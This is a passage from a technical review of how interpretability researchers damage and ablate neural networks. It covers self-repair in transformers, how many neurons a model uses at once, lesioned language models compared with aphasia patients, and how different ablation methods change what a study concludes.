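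Targeted damage, in which the experimenter selects parts by their size, activity or role, can make a network look either fragile or robust. If a unit receives eight contributions of 1 and 92 of 0.01, removing the weakest 92 lowers its total input of 8.92 by 10%, while removing 92 at random lowers it by 92% on average. The effect was milder in Turvey's memory networks, which tolerated more cuts when the weakest connections were removed first.

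Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, applied this kind of targeting to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer's MLP in this model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's average prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%.

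Tigges and colleagues chose the weakest activations afresh for each token, so they could silence a neuron (the usual name for a hidden unit of an MLP) for one token and leave it active for the next. The result shows that a model uses few of its neurons strongly at any one moment, not that it could do without 92% of them.

The share of neurons a model needs depends on the model and on which neurons are counted. The group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because larger models have so many more neurons. The number also rose in the three other families they compared, by factors ranging from 1.4 in Granite to about 6 in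 Qwen3. Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8% leaves out one expert that is always switched on in their model, which they did not damage. With that expert included, their method kept about 18% of the active neurons.

Larger models depend on a smaller fraction of their neurons at any moment, so random damage is less likely to hit a neuron in use. Each prediction also involves more neurons in total, so losing any one of them should matter less.

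### Repair by later components

A network can also lose an important part without much visible harm because later parts compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens without retraining, during the same run in which the part is missing.

An early example came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small by Wang and colleagues. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced much of this behavior to three attention heads, which are components of an attention layer. These three heads copy the right name into the prediction. When the researchers disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before began copying the name instead.

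In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour when a model recalled facts. After they disabled one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution to the right answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair can't simply be an adaptation to losing units during training.

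Researchers measure self-repair by comparing an attention head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the head's own output adds to the score of the right token. The total effect is how much that score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 2.0 and removing it lowers the score by 1.2, later components have made up 0.8, or 40% of the loss.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair across several model families on varied ordinary text. Models usually recovered partially when a single attention head was removed, but the amount varied greatly from one passage to another, and some models overcorrected. No single percentage therefore describes how much a model recovers, and the near-complete recovery in GPT-2 small was measured on only one narrow task.

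They also found that up to 30% of a removed head's direct effect could return without a backup component taking over its job. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size, so if removing a head shrinks the stream, every other contribution grows slightly. Suppose a head contributes 2 to a score of 10, and removing it makes the stream 5% smaller. The remaining 8 becomes 8 / 0.95, or about 8.4, which restores roughly a fifth of the loss.

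Reduced suppression can also offset part of the damage. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues describe a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a token's score when the token has already appeared in the text and earlier components are predicting it. Suppose a name-copying head adds 3 to the score for "Mary" and the suppressing head responds by subtracting 1. Without the first head, the second no longer subtracts 1, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3, even though no other component supplies the name. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the name task to this mechanism.

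Only the backup heads are redundant, in that they can do the same job as the damaged head. Such duplicates are compatible with either kind of code. Rescaling and reduced suppression soften the damage even if one head did the whole job. An experimenter can separate a head's own contribution from the repair by holding all later components at their undamaged values.

### One main job for most neurons

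Evidence about what individual neurons do bears more directly than any damage curve on whether networks distribute information across neurons. For several years, that evidence seemed to favour shared codes, in which one neuron helps represent several concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

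In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. He estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributed many apparent mixtures to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

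The 90% figure is rough, as Cammarata says. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one job. It is also a percentage of poles, not neurons, and silencing a neuron whose two poles have different jobs would remove both jobs.

Other researchers objected more strongly. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the meaning of "readable" too far. These objections mostly concern how much of a whole model anyone can now explain, and they don't settle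 whether most neurons mix unrelated concepts.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a model's neurons and what they contribute to its output. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and found that it usually takes changes to many neurons, generally ones representing concepts related to a fact, to make a model get that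 fact wrong.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how both findings can be true. It adds the name "John" when the model recalls the author of the fourth Gospel, and also when it recalls the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron has one function, so the code is local with respect to the name. But the code is distributed with respect to the facts, because the neuron is used for at least two unrelated ones, just as a letter unit in the reading model is used for many words.

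If these findings hold for most neurons, a language model can tolerate the loss of individual neurons even if those neurons don't mix unrelated concepts. Each fact draws on many neurons, so losing one does little harm.

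## Damaged language models compared with people who have aphasia

People who have aphasia after a stroke often have trouble finding words. Clinicians test this by asking them to name pictures, because the kinds of errors they make help to show what has gone wrong. Several research groups have damaged large language models to see whether the models make the same errors. One study also compares adding noise to weights with setting them to zero.

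### Naming pictures with a damaged model

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), Yang and colleagues compared 278 stroke patients with LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA consists of an image-processing network followed by a language model with 40 layers. The researchers left the image network intact and damaged one layer of the language model at a time.

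The patients and the damaged models took the same test of 175 pictures, and each answer fell into one of seven categories:

| Category | Possible answer to a picture of a butterfly |
|---|---|
| Correct | "butterfly" |
| Semantic error (related meaning) | "moth" |
| Formal error (similar sound) | "buttercup" |
| Mixed error (both) | "dragonfly" |
| Unrelated error | "table" |
| Neologism (invented word) | "flitterfly" |
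| No response | Silence, or a description |

Damaged versions of LLaVA called peas "corn" and a tractor "sassd". A trained classifier sorted the model's answers and agreed with expert judgements 89% of the time. Yang and colleagues left out 17 pictures that the intact model couldn't name and scaled the results up to 175 pictures.

Each lesion had three settings: the layer, the share of its 5,120 units to damage, and the noise level. Yang and colleagues applied multiplicative noise with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0 to every weight of the chosen units. This damage is severe, since about 18% of the multipliers are negative at the lowest noise level and 31% at the highest, and a negative multiplier reverses a weight's effect. The researchers ran each of the 4,000 combinations of settings with 50 random seeds, which determined the units to damage, producing 200,000 damaged models.

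The model named an average of 20% of the pictures correctly when the damage was in the first layer and 72% when it was in the last. When the early layers were damaged, the model mostly gave no answer. Semantic errors came mainly from damage to the middle and upper layers, and neologisms came from heavy noise in roughly the last dozen layers.

Damaged LLaVA rarely made formal errors, which replace the correct word with a real word that sounds similar. Among patients who mostly made this kind of error, it accounted for about 38% of answers, but it never exceeded about 8% in the model, even when the most susceptible layer was damaged. Yang and colleagues suggest that LLaVA doesn't organise its vocabulary by sound, so damage makes it invent a word instead of choosing a similar-sounding real one.

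### The best seed and the typical seed

A damaged model matched a patient on a category if their counts differed by no more than twice the usual variation between two sittings of the test. For 97.8% of patients, at least one model matched on six or more of the seven categories, and for 79.5%, at least one matched on all seven.

These figures depend on an enormous search, as the results of less extensive searches show:

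| How the researchers chose a damaged model for each patient | Patients matched on at least six categories |
|---|---|
| One model at random | 13.4% |
| The best of five random models | 34.9% |
| The settings with the best single result, judged by their median seed | 55.8% |
| The settings with the best median result across seeds | 59.4% |
| The best of 4,000 models with one seed, averaged over seeds | 90.9% |
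| The best of all 200,000 models | 97.8% |

A patient's best settings therefore often gave a much worse match when the seed changed. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the choice of units adds precision. But a search through 50 times as many models would find more matches even if the choice of units revealed nothing about the patient. A stricter test would check whether the chosen model also predicts something the researchers didn't use to select it, such as which pictures the patient gets wrong.

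Some categories are easy to match. The average patient produced only 14 neologisms, and the tolerance was about 23 answers, so a model that never invented a word would still match that patient in this category.

Some evidence suggests that the resemblance is real. Yang and colleagues generated artificial error profiles with the same averages as the damaged models' profiles. The best of five model profiles matched 34.9% of patients on at least six categories, compared with 25.8% for the best of five artificial ones. But the model profiles had no advantage when the researchers required only five matching categories.

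### Noise against zeroing

Before the main study, Yang and colleagues compared noise with two other methods, which they called "ablation" and "zero", on a group of 81 patients. They reported the match rates in two tables, a summary and a breakdown by number of categories matched, and the two disagree:

| Result | Noise | "Ablation" | "Zero" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of seeds | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All seven categories matched (breakdown) | 36.5% | 26.5% | 6.7% |
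| All seven categories matched (summary) | 64.3% | 44.9% | 35.5% |
| At least six matched (breakdown) | 80.7% | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| At least six matched (summary) | 99.9% | 84.6% | 91.1% |
| Variation between seeds (summary) | 5.3% | 9.5% | 23.6% |

The summary specifies a tolerance but the breakdown doesn't, so a stricter tolerance might explain the breakdown's lower rates. The summary's average of 99.9% is wrong. A separate stability table shows that at least one of the ten noise seeds matched only 74 of the 81 patients, so the average would be 99.1% even if the other nine had matched everyone.

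Noise comes first in every row, which is partly why Yang and colleagues chose it for the main study. But the comparison gave noise an advantage. They list the same layers, shares of units and noise levels for all three methods, although the noise level makes no difference to a weight that is set to zero. For each layer and share of units, noise was therefore tested at about ten strengths and the other methods at only one. Having more models to choose from raises the match rate by itself, as the difference between one random model and the best of five shows. A fairer test would use a single noise level.

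The unequal numbers of seeds don't bias the average match rates, but they make the figures for variation less reliable. With six seeds, a measured variation of 9.5% is compatible with a true value from about 6% to 23%, assuming a normal distribution. The evidence that noise gives more stable results than "ablation" is therefore weak.

The gap between "ablation" and "zero" is harder to explain. Both methods silence the chosen units, so their results should differ only because of the random seeds. Yet "ablation" matched about 16 more patients exactly than "zero" did, while each method's results varied by only about four patients from seed to seed. The two programs must have differed in some other way. This gap of 20 percentage points is twice the lead of noise over "ablation", so that lead could also come from a detail of the programming.

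Zeroing may also be too mild to imitate severe aphasia. Setting all of a layer's weights to zero is equivalent to deleting the layer, and Lad and colleagues found that this usually leaves most of a language model's predictions unchanged. A noisy layer adds a wrong signal to the input of later layers. Noise might therefore match more patients because it covers a wider range of severity, not because its errors are more humanlike.

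*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* uses the same noise levels in about 37 million naming attempts. It justifies using noise instead of zeroing partly on the grounds that noise preserves the statistical structure of the weights while making their signal less reliable. The claim about structure is doubtful at these levels, because the noise multiplies the typical size of the affected weights by 1.5 to 2.2.

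### Different damage, similar errors

Yang and colleagues warn that "a correspondence of outputs does not imply a correspondence of mechanisms", and their own results illustrate this. For six patients, they compared the damage settings that gave the best single result with those that gave the best median result. The settings differed for all six, so each patient had two matches. One patient's profile, for example, matched both a model with light damage to 10% of the units in layer 10 and one with heavier damage to 30% of the units in layer 34. A good match therefore can't show which layer corresponds to the injured part of a patient's brain, or whether any layer does.

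The choice of units within a layer also made little difference. When the researchers damaged only the units most involved in naming pictures, the match rate changed by about one percentage point.

### Damaging parts linked to grammar or meaning

Other researchers have tried to reproduce particular types of aphasia by damaging specific parts of a model. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with little grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

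Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, looked for the parts of the language model OLMoE that matter for grammar and for meaning. They scrambled the model's 1,024 experts one at a time instead of silencing them, because damaged brain tissue often remains active. Scrambling any one of 1,020 experts lowered the model's score on a grammar test, but only 551 affected its score on a test of meaning.

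The researchers then damaged the most important experts for each test as a group, leaving out a few that ranked highly on both. Damaging the top 10% for grammar reduced accuracy on the grammar test from 75% to 57% (guessing would give 50%). Damaging the top 10% for meaning reduced the correlation between the model's and people's judgements of sentence similarity from 0.57 to 0.11. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the model with damaged grammar experts wrote "classic" five times in a row. The model with 20% of its meaning experts damaged wrote about "the process of a process".

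These answers resemble the two types of aphasia, but Wang and colleagues report each lesion's scores only on the test it was meant to impair, which isn't enough to show a dissociation.

The same group's *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares OLMoE with OLMo, a similar model without experts. The researchers trained each model on transcripts from people with one type of aphasia and ranked its components by their contribution to that training. They then damaged up to the top 2% of these components and gave the models a text-only version of a standard clinical test.

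Damage to these components lowered the scores more than damage to the same number of random ones. In OLMoE, the lesions linked to Wernicke's aphasia did more harm than those linked to Broca's, whereas in OLMo the two had similar effects at the highest level of damage. Location mattered, but the chosen components may be important for language in general. A better control would be to damage equally important components with no link to either type of aphasia. The paper describes both silencing and scrambling, but it plots clinical scores only for scrambling, so readers can't tell from these scores whether the kind of damage mattered.

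### A stricter comparison with patients

Roll and colleagues examined such resemblances more closely in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026). They lesioned five models with about a billion weights each. Each lesion zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one part of one layer, either one of four parts of the attention mechanism or one of three parts of the MLP. Another language model then checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms of aphasia.

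MLP damage made the text vaguer and more formulaic, while attention damage caused relatively more problems with fluency and word form. This difference was reliable but small, about the same size as the effect of increasing severity by one step. Given the symptoms from a single lesion, a classifier could tell MLP damage from attention damage only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a smaller check, changing the random choice of weights altered the symptoms almost as much as damaging a different part.

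Damage to early layers caused most of the problems with grammar and meaning, and damage to roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect. In LLaVA, however, heavy noise in the last layers produced many neologisms. The kind of damage may explain the difference, because zeroing a late layer removes little, while noise can add a wrong signal just before the model outputs a word. But the two studies also used different models and tests.

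Roll and colleagues got broadly similar results when they replaced the weights with their average instead of zero. The two kinds of damage were nearly the same, though, because the average was only 0.2% of the size of the original weights.

They also checked human speech for the same symptoms, using AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings from people with and without aphasia. The table shows how often symptoms of each type appeared, on average, in people's stories and in the models' longer answers:

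| Type of symptom | People | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Word form | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition, stock phrases and going off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

The damaged models differ greatly from people but little from the intact models, so much of the contrast with people reflects how these small models write even without damage. The researchers had the models choose the most probable token at every step, which encourages repetition. The averages also include many lesions that did little harm.

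Symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In a set of expert-checked texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in the models. Of the 306 human texts, 50 fitted the definition of a classic type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did.

When Roll and colleagues looked for lesions that resembled a particular type of aphasia, they could still find them. This selection may partly explain why studies that search for the best match report much closer agreement with patients.

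## Choosing an ablation method for a modern network

Researchers who ablate part of a modern network have to decide what to put in its place. Some activations are never near zero in normal use, and the network may respond badly if one is set to zero. Other replacements reduce this problem, but ablations that use them measure slightly different things.

### What replaces the signal

The ablated part can be a single unit, an attention head or a whole layer. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a chosen set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the part's activation on another input. Researchers often call this counterfactual ablation when the two inputs differ in only one respect, such as a name. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced optimal ablation, which sets the activation to the constant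 that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. They train this constant while holding the rest of the model fixed.

Gaussian corruption adds normally distributed noise to activations, usually to the embeddings of a few important words. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the network. Path ablation changes only what one component receives from another. Weight pruning permanently sets selected weights to zero, usually to make a network smaller.

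Each method has a counterpart among the older lesions, but the match is rarely exact:

| Modern method | Closest older lesion | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Unit removal | Can apply to a single token or input, while a lesion is permanent |
| Mean ablation | Unit removal | Receivers still get the part's average signal |
| Resample ablation | Activation noise | The original signal is gone, not just disturbed |
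| Optimal ablation | Unit removal, then retraining | Only the replacement constant learns |
| Gaussian corruption | Activation noise | The noise usually enters once, at the input, so it is more like a blurred word than a damaged network |
| Path ablation | Connection severing | The path is a deliberate choice and carries many numbers at once |
| Weight pruning | Connection severing | Usually targets the smallest weights, and retraining often follows |

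In a simple network, mean ablation is equivalent to removing a unit and correcting the biases of its receivers. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 5, and a receiver has a weight of 0.4 from it. Removing the unit lowers the receiver's input by 2 on average. Mean ablation keeps this average input of 2, which has the same effect as removing the unit and raising the receiver's bias by 2.

### How far each method moves an activation

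Suppose an activation a varies from input to input, with mean μ and variance V. If a constant c replaces it, the change is a − c. This is the sum of a − μ, which averages zero, and μ − c, which is fixed, so the expected squared change is

E[(a − c)²] = V + (μ − c)²

Zero ablation sets c to 0, and mean ablation sets it to μ. In resampling, the replacement is an independent draw with the same mean and variance, so the means cancel and the variances add. For an activation with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, the methods compare as follows:

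| Method | Expected squared change | With μ = 5 and V = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | V + μ² | 26 |
| Mean ablation | V | 1 |
| Resample ablation | 2V | 2 |

Removing a constant that carries no information about the input accounts for 25 of the 26 for zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads. Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

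The formulas imply that zero and mean ablation should agree when the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this. The researchers ablated the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical tasks and compared the accuracy losses. In five families of models with average activations near zero, including Llama and Mistral, the losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The paper doesn't make clear whether mean ablation replaced each unit's activation with that unit's own average or with one average shared by all units. A shared average near zero would make the two methods almost identical, even if some individual units had large averages.

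Small means can also matter when many units are ablated at once. Suppose a receiver adds up n independent activations, each with a weight of 1, a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1. Mean ablation of all n changes the receiver's input by an expected squared amount of n. Zero ablation gives n + 0.01n², because the lost means all have the same sign and add up. For one unit, the figures are 1 and 1.01, but for 1,000 units they are 1,000 and 11,000. Weights of mixed sign would reduce the difference, but two methods that give similar results on single units can still give different results on large groups.

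Resampling changes an activation less when the replacement comes from a matched prompt. If the old and new activations each have variance V and their correlation is ρ, the expected squared change falls from 2V to 2V(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 1, that is 0.2, compared with 1 for mean ablation.

### Damage from unfamiliar states

A large effect may show only that the ablation pushed the network into a state that normal inputs almost never produce. For example, suppose a later unit turns on only when the activation with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 falls below 1.5. If the activation is normally distributed, this happens on about one input in 4,300, but zero ablation turns the unit on for every input. If the unit suppresses the right answer, accuracy collapses, even though the activation's normal variation almost never affects the answer.

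Li and Janson call this kind of harm "spoofing" and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the part carried. A spoofed network may process its input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that no input would produce. Massive activations are an extreme case, since setting them to zero ruins a model but setting them to their mean is harmless.

Mean ablation isn't always safer than zero ablation, though. In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Morcos and colleagues reported that clamping filters to their average activations did significantly more harm than clamping them to zero in networks that classified small photographs, so they used zero in all their other experiments. They warned that clamping to a value the network rarely produces is likely to damage performance severely.

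The squared change can't explain their result, because it is always smallest when a unit's output is replaced with its mean. A likely explanation is that their networks used units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. Suppose such a unit outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 9, so the expected squared change is 10 for zero ablation and 9 for mean ablation. But zero ablation leaves the output unchanged on 90% of inputs, whereas mean ablation changes it on all of them, to 1, a value the unit never outputs.

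Resampling uses only values that the part produces, but it can still combine them unnaturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two units whose joint activity always stays within a circle. If the radius is 1, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Copying the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that resampling must eventually produce a state outside the natural range if that range has any shape other than a box aligned with the units. They also stress that such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference.

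An intervention can also lead to the opposite error, by producing the expected result through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

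Measuring how far an altered activation is from normal ones did not work as a safeguard against false successes. On a task that involved choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying them. If anything, interventions that relied on a hidden pathway tended to produce activations closer to normal.

Liu and Chen also looked for such false successes in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their normal range. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes from one kind of optimised search relied on such units. The problem seems rare for simple interventions, although this check can miss unnatural combinations of normal values.

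### Conclusions that changed with the method

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the method of corruption can change where a fact seems to be stored. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the landmark's name. They then restored the original activations in five neighbouring MLP layers at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the name with noise, but the peak almost disappeared when they swapped in the name of a similar landmark, such as the Colosseum. Across several versions of the test, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped name.

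The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so its expected squared size was nine times the embeddings' variance. Swapping in an unrelated token's embedding would give an expected squared change of only about twice the variance. Zhang and Nanda also found signs that the noise disrupted the network's normal workings. In the name task from *Interpretability in the Wild*, the name-copying heads normally give 58% of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names kept the same attention pattern but exchanged the names' roles. Adding noise made the heads divide their attention almost evenly between the two names, 26% to 21%.

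Zhang and Nanda did not conclude that results obtained with noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. Li and Janson later replaced the noise with a trained constant. For attention layers, this raised the highest effect from 20.2% to 42.6% and lowered the average effect of a group of middle layers from 7.0% to 1.7%. The noise had apparently made the difference between important and unimportant layers look smaller.

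The choice matters even more when researchers test a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is supposed to account for a behaviour. They usually ablate everything outside the circuit and measure its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's performance is left. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a common definition:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

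Here m is the measure of performance, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If C, M and ∅ score 3.3, 4.0 and 0.5, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. Both m(C) and m(∅) depend on the ablation method.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined the circuit for the name task, which its discoverers had found to recover 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they ablated connections instead of whole components, and lower scores when they used resampled values instead of the mean. In the version that best matched the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

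Even the order of averaging made a difference. Suppose the model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. Averaging the margins first, then dividing the circuit's average by the model's, gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

Miller and colleagues used a tiny network that runs a known program to explain why no single method is correct. At each position in a text, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. One of its connections carries only the position, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces the position with an identical copy. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit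 depends on whether working out the position is part of the task.

Li and Janson disagree that the methods are equally legitimate. When they ablated single heads and MLP layers on the name task, optimal ablation changed the predictions, for the median component, only 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. They conclude that spoofing causes most of the damage that the older methods measure.

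In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues provide a more recent test. They scored four circuits for the name task, one found by hand and three by automated searches, under three methods of ablation:

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC search | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG search | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
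| Edge Pruning search | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

A score of 1 matches the full model, and a higher score means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the model does. The Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from 1 under mean ablation but the closest under resampling. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Zhang and colleagues chose the sizes of the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits by their scores under resampling. But it confirms that a ranking of circuits can depend on the ablation method.

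*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports the most drastic change. Some code-completion circuits that the researchers had found and tested with matched prompts scored 0.00 under mean ablation, although another still scored 0.92. The pattern suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the method as more connections outside them are ablated. The formulas would lead one to expect this, because activations from a matched prompt differ little from the originals, while mean ablation removes all the variation in every ablated part.

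### Conclusions that survived a change of method

Zero and mean ablation agree better when researchers remove only a small number of important parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the two methods across six tasks and five language models, removing each task's circuit and measuring the loss of accuracy on every task. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, the losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how the neurons were chosen.

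Their main conclusion was also the same. Removing the heads and MLP layers used for one task harmed other tasks about as much as that task, whereas removing its neurons mostly harmed that task. With one method of choosing neurons, the difference in harm between that task and the others was 29 percentage points under zero ablation and 36 under mean ablation.

How the parts were chosen mattered more than the replacement value. Two selection methods produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that one of these methods produced for two different tasks shared 56%. A researcher who varies the ablation but not the selection method could therefore miss the larger source of disagreement.

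*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the choice of ablation method greatly changed the size of an effect but not its direction. The researchers ablated the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that contributed most to language tasks. Replacing the neurons' activations with counterfactual values lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for zeros and 6.2 for means. Accuracy on other tasks never fell by more than 0.7 points. Counterfactual values may do the most harm because they add evidence for a different answer, while means only remove evidence for the right one.

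Two smaller comparisons also found similar effects across ablation methods. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model learn, from examples, a false rule of addition in which every sum is one too high. Removing these heads reduced use of the false rule to 0% and raised ordinary addition to 100% under all three ablation methods tested.

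Neither mean nor zero ablation is less harmful in every network. Mean ablation did more harm than zero ablation in the image networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, but in these language models the two usually did about the same harm, and zero ablation was often slightly worse.

### Matching the method to the question

Zero ablation is the most literal test of whether a network can work without a part. It needs no reference inputs, and it is the right choice for someone who plans to delete the part. *Thinking Sparks!* used it partly because the versions of mean ablation the researchers tried hardly distinguished between groups of heads. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model cannot work well with the heads completely removed, not as a measure of what the heads normally do.

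Li and Janson make a good argument for using optimal ablation to measure how much a network needs a part's information. Optimal ablation replaces the part's output with the constant that does the least harm on average. Any other replacement that doesn't depend on the input is either a constant or a random choice among constants, so its average harm can't be lower. The optimal constant also removes all of the part's information about the input, so any extra harm from zero, mean or resample ablation can't come from losing that information.

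The weakness of this argument is that training can turn the constant into a partial repair. If every prompt in the test calls for a name, a constant that makes names more likely will help, even though the ablated component may itself have helped produce names. When researchers ablate hundreds of components at once, the trained constants can also compensate for one another. *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, describes a typical procedure that starts from the mean, trains for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if results on separate examples no longer improve. Stopping early guards against memorising the training prompts, but it doesn't prevent the constants from acting as repairs.

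Any test of necessity can also miss parts that have a substitute. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, replacing either A or B with its value from a corrupted prompt breaks the behaviour. If it needs only one, replacing just A or just B does nothing. Running the experiment in reverse, by starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring one part at a time, solves this problem, because in the second case restoring either A or B brings the behaviour back. This reverse test shows whether a part is sufficient, but it misses parts that work only together.

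Resampling from matched prompts is the most precise way to find out what a part's varying signal carries. For example, a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Substituting activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals the parts that process the landmark, while substituting activations from an Italian version of the sentence reveals those that process the language. Neither substitution reveals a part that only detects that the sentence is about a location, because all three prompts are about a location.

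The result therefore depends on the reference inputs as well as on the network. If the set of prompts is narrow, the ablation misses parts of the network whose signal is the same across all of them. If the prompts are badly matched, it changes several things at once. For some behaviours, no good match exists. Mean ablation doesn't need paired prompts, but its average still depends on the inputs used to compute it. Miller and colleagues found that the score of the name circuit kept rising as they added prompts to the set used for the average.

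Only path ablation can show which route a signal takes. In the earlier example of copy suppression, removing the name-copying head lowered the score by 2. Cutting only that head's direct path to the output would lower it by 3, and cutting only its path to the suppressing head would raise it by 1. Removing the whole head gives only the sum of these two opposing effects. The drawback of path ablation is that a transformer has very many paths. Every component can read the output of every earlier one, so the number of complete routes from input to output grows exponentially with depth.

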